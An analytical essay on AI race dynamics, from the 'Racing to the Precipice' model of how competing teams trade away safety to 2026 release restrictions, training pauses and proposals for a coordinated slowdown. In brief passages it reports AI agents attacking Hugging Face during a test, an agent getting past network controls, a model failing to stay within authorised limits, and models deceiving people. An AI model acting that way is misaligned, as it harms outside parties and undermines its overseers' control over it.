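*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to model how much safety competing teams will choose. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causes a disaster.

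A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. The team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster if e is 1, and doesn't mind who wins if e is 0.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster, the second team can win only by choosing a level slightly below s − Δ. The expected value to the second team is then just under s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win, where e is its enmity toward the leader. It is better off undercutting the leader whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can't choose a safety level above Δ/e without inviting its rival to take the lead by being more reckless. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader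 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Doubling the gap would reduce that chance to 60%.

The table applies the model's formulas with µ set to 2, so capability can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by abandoning all safety precautions.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with 2 teams, e = 1 | With 5 teams, e = 1 | With 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
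| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger, partly because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. The average gap between them is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. More teams can mean less danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

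When teams act alone, a team that can see a rival just behind it has more reason to cut corners than one that doesn't know where it stands. This is a problem for AI companies, because outsiders constantly rank their models. But Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements, so knowing a rival's strength is useful when teams are trying to slow down together.

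The model assumes that the first AI will be enormously powerful. If near-peers can prevent anyone from dominating, losing the race is less bad, so e is lower. With a gap of 0.1, the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.1 when e is 1, but 0.5 when e is 0.2. Near-peers narrow the gap, which reduces the safety level the leader can choose, but they may also lower e, which raises it. This helps only if developers believe that near-peers can prevent domination, since a company that expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage will behave as if e were high.

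Safety can also help a company compete, which the model leaves out. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practices. He thinks this works best for the leading company, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The incentive is real, but it is probably weaker for practices that would delay a rival by months than for those that cost it a little money.

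### Time for the world and slack for the leader

A slow takeoff tends to give the leader close rivals, but the researchers Cotton-Barratt and Ord think it makes a good outcome more likely. Safety researchers today have to guess what powerful AI will look like. In a slow takeoff they would have a much better idea, which could make their work several times more valuable. Concern would also spread through society, and the total amount of safety work might grow by a factor of hundreds. Competitors would have time to catch up, which might keep the balance of power closer to today's and make the outcome less dependent on any single AI behaving well. Cotton-Barratt and Ord are not sure, however, that having many powerful systems is good overall.

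Companies would do much of this safety work for ordinary commercial reasons. If a model lies to customers or deletes their files, its developer has to fix it. But commercial pressure only leads companies to fix faults that people notice. Some of the work also takes time, because even a hundred times as many researchers can't find out in a week how a model behaves over a year.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives a similar reason for wanting more time now. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because studying that year's models to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn much more from them.

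These benefits go to the whole world and are different from slack for the leader. Suppose a fast takeoff lasts two months and the leader is two years ahead. The leader could stop for a year and still be first, but if it carries on, everyone else gets two months' warning. If a slow takeoff instead lasts four years and the leader is four months ahead, researchers and governments have four years to study real systems, but no single developer can add more than about four months to that.

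The leader in the slow takeoff may therefore be in a safer world but have less power to make it safer. The leader can't stop its rivals by force, because a pivotal act requires a much larger advantage. It can still publish its safety methods, warn governments and try to persuade other developers to slow down.

### Restricted releases in 2026

Anthropic tried selective deployment with Mythos Preview. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company held Mythos back for four months for safety. The delay ran from February to June, although the partners who searched for software flaws had the model from April. Amodei estimated that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an article critical of the company.

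OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was nearly as good at hacking as Anthropic's model, in the same month. Anthropic kept its own model from the public for weeks after that. OpenAI had its own safeguards, so customers could not simply get from it whatever Anthropic had refused them. But safeguards on open-weight models are easy to remove, and by October the best open-weight model was nearly as good at hacking as the leading models of March or April. Anthropic's restriction therefore gave defenders several months, which was not enough time for open-source maintainers to patch most of the reported flaws.

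OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra in September, after naming it the first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking under its own safety rules. The company gave a small group of testers the full hacking abilities and released a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. Astra had almost no general lead to lose. On an index of overall ability from the research firm Artificial Analysis, it was level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in early September, and by the end of the month Claude Opus 5.5 had passed both. Astra's lead in hacking may have lasted longer, which a general index would not show.

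Later that month, according to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. By 19 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. The blogger Zvi's *AI #195* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's latest Fable model on Epoch's index and trailed it by three points on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI thus gave up a release without falling clearly behind. Skipping a model sets a company back less than the example of three months' testing suggests if the company can apply what it learned from that model to the next one.

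### Promises to pause

A lead also affects what a company is willing to promise. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause work on larger models, or delay their release, whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. It dropped this pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi discusses a critic's complaint that the new policy abandons the commitment to slow down or stop on its own.

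That condition makes sense if a pause would only hand the lead to someone less careful. But it may rarely be met, because the leading model usually keeps its place on Epoch's index for only weeks. A company could nearly always say that it lacked a significant lead, so the rule would require caution mainly of a company that was far ahead.

Both companies paused anyway. In August, after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI stopped training its latest models after another agent got past its network controls.

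Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation in August to a yellow flag in a motor race, when all drivers must slow down and none may overtake. But he noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement. If one company loses four weeks and its rival loses three, the first loses only one week relative to its rival. Two companies can therefore pause for much longer without falling far behind if they do so at about the same time, but without an agreement each has to hope that the other won't restart first.

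Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher quoted in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, argued that the situation had become so dangerous that it was rational for a company to stop even if no others joined it, and that its decision would make it easier for others to follow. Zvi wasn't ready to agree, but thought the argument had become much stronger.

Irving's claim depends on how much danger each company adds. Suppose two companies each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if they continue. Together they create a 19% risk, which falls to 10% if one stops. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100 and giving up the race as a loss of 5, stopping prevents an expected loss of 9 in exchange for a loss of 5. But if each company adds only a 2% risk, stopping prevents an expected loss of only about 2, less than the 5 lost by giving up. The example assumes that the remaining company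 doesn't become more reckless, which is less likely if the two were close.

### Slowing down together

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The statement describes each company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Zvi also quotes, suggested that companies create "buffers" between large steps in capability. The slow pace of human research used to provide these pauses, but automated research could remove them. He proposed a group of companies with a limited exemption from competition law, so that they could share safety methods and enforce delays.

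In his September essay, Amodei took up the idea and proposed a three-step plan. AI companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with employee-like access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

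Governments were less enthusiastic. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but it has no legal force.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the initial stage that gives a model its basic abilities, by at least six weeks. The company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this a very substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. So Anthropic slowed its own training without a clear lead, though its February policy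 did not require it to do so.

The delay is partial. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects are continuing and will make up some of the lost time. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to working on safety and security, and over 100 more employees are following. Anthropic says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

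How much progress a six-week delay gives up also depends on how fast the developer is improving its models. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* cites an estimate by the research organisation METR, based on Anthropic's internal data, that the company is now improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as the year before. At twice the speed, a six-week delay gives up as much progress as a three-month delay would have a year earlier. The estimate is newer than Anthropic's own finding in September that the pace had not doubled for any sustained period.

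Anthropic now also waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable, though it can use the model for safety and security work immediately. This selective deployment inside the company limits the feedback that could cause an intelligence explosion. Amodei wants the law to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

Such a law would make caution much less of a competitive disadvantage for each company. If both companies in the opening example had to spend three extra months on every model, the leader would still be four months ahead after the second model. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article, reports that on 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI also called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans until developers have proved their safeguards for the next level.

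### Whether anyone can check

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has really slowed down. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule and that the company alone will decide when its security and alignment work is good enough. It also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. But Tech Trenches believes Anthropic did delay something, because the company had already mentioned a delay in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement could have legal consequences.

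Evaluators inside a company could check such claims, but only if they can see enough. Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have let evaluators in without showing them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. An agreement on pace also needs a way to measure it. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity could reveal progress before a company releases a product, but it might miss progress from later training, such as the reinforcement learning that OpenAI paused in August.

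By 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, the United States had passed no new law to slow development, but there were proposals. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes plans in California for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors, and a revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that covers catastrophic risks from self-improving AI.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objects that Amodei's rules would favour large companies, which can afford the fixed costs more easily than small ones. That is a good argument against applying the same rules to every small business that adapts a model, but a weaker one against a waiting period for the few developers at the frontier. A law that covered only those few would still have to deal with other developers as they caught up.

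### How much time a joint slowdown could provide

When American companies slow down together, the delay is limited by the group's lead over the closest outside developer, not by the companies' leads over one another. That developer is probably Chinese at present, and Amodei estimates that the lead over it is rarely more than six to 12 months. If the lead were nine months and every required wait delayed American progress by its full length, three 90-day waits would use it up, as would between four and five 60-day waits. Some research would continue during each wait, so the actual delay would be shorter.

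In September Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability. American companies probably couldn't gain that much time just by using up their lead over China. He also wants tighter controls on chip exports and better protection against theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. If these measures halved China's pace, a nine-month lead would last 18 months. The measures could also make China more suspicious that a slowdown is meant to keep it behind.

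A follower that relies on copying may catch up with a leader that has stopped advancing, but copying can't take it past the frontier. Zvi thinks China is further from being able to push the frontier forward than Amodei suggests. If American developers paused together, the United States might therefore lose its lead without China immediately gaining one. But Chinese developers could use the pause to improve, and AI that does research would make them less dependent on copying.

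A pause can also lead to a larger jump in capability when it ends. If the world's supply of AI chips doubled during a year without large training runs, developers could resume with runs twice as large as before. The next model might then be a bigger step than the one they had delayed, and safety researchers would have had no intermediate system to study. Slowing development to small, regular steps avoids some of this danger but requires closer monitoring than a complete halt.

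Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk from superintelligence very small will take many years of slower development, and that even a year or two would be far too little. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he expects an international agreement to be necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing, and look for ways to slow China down.
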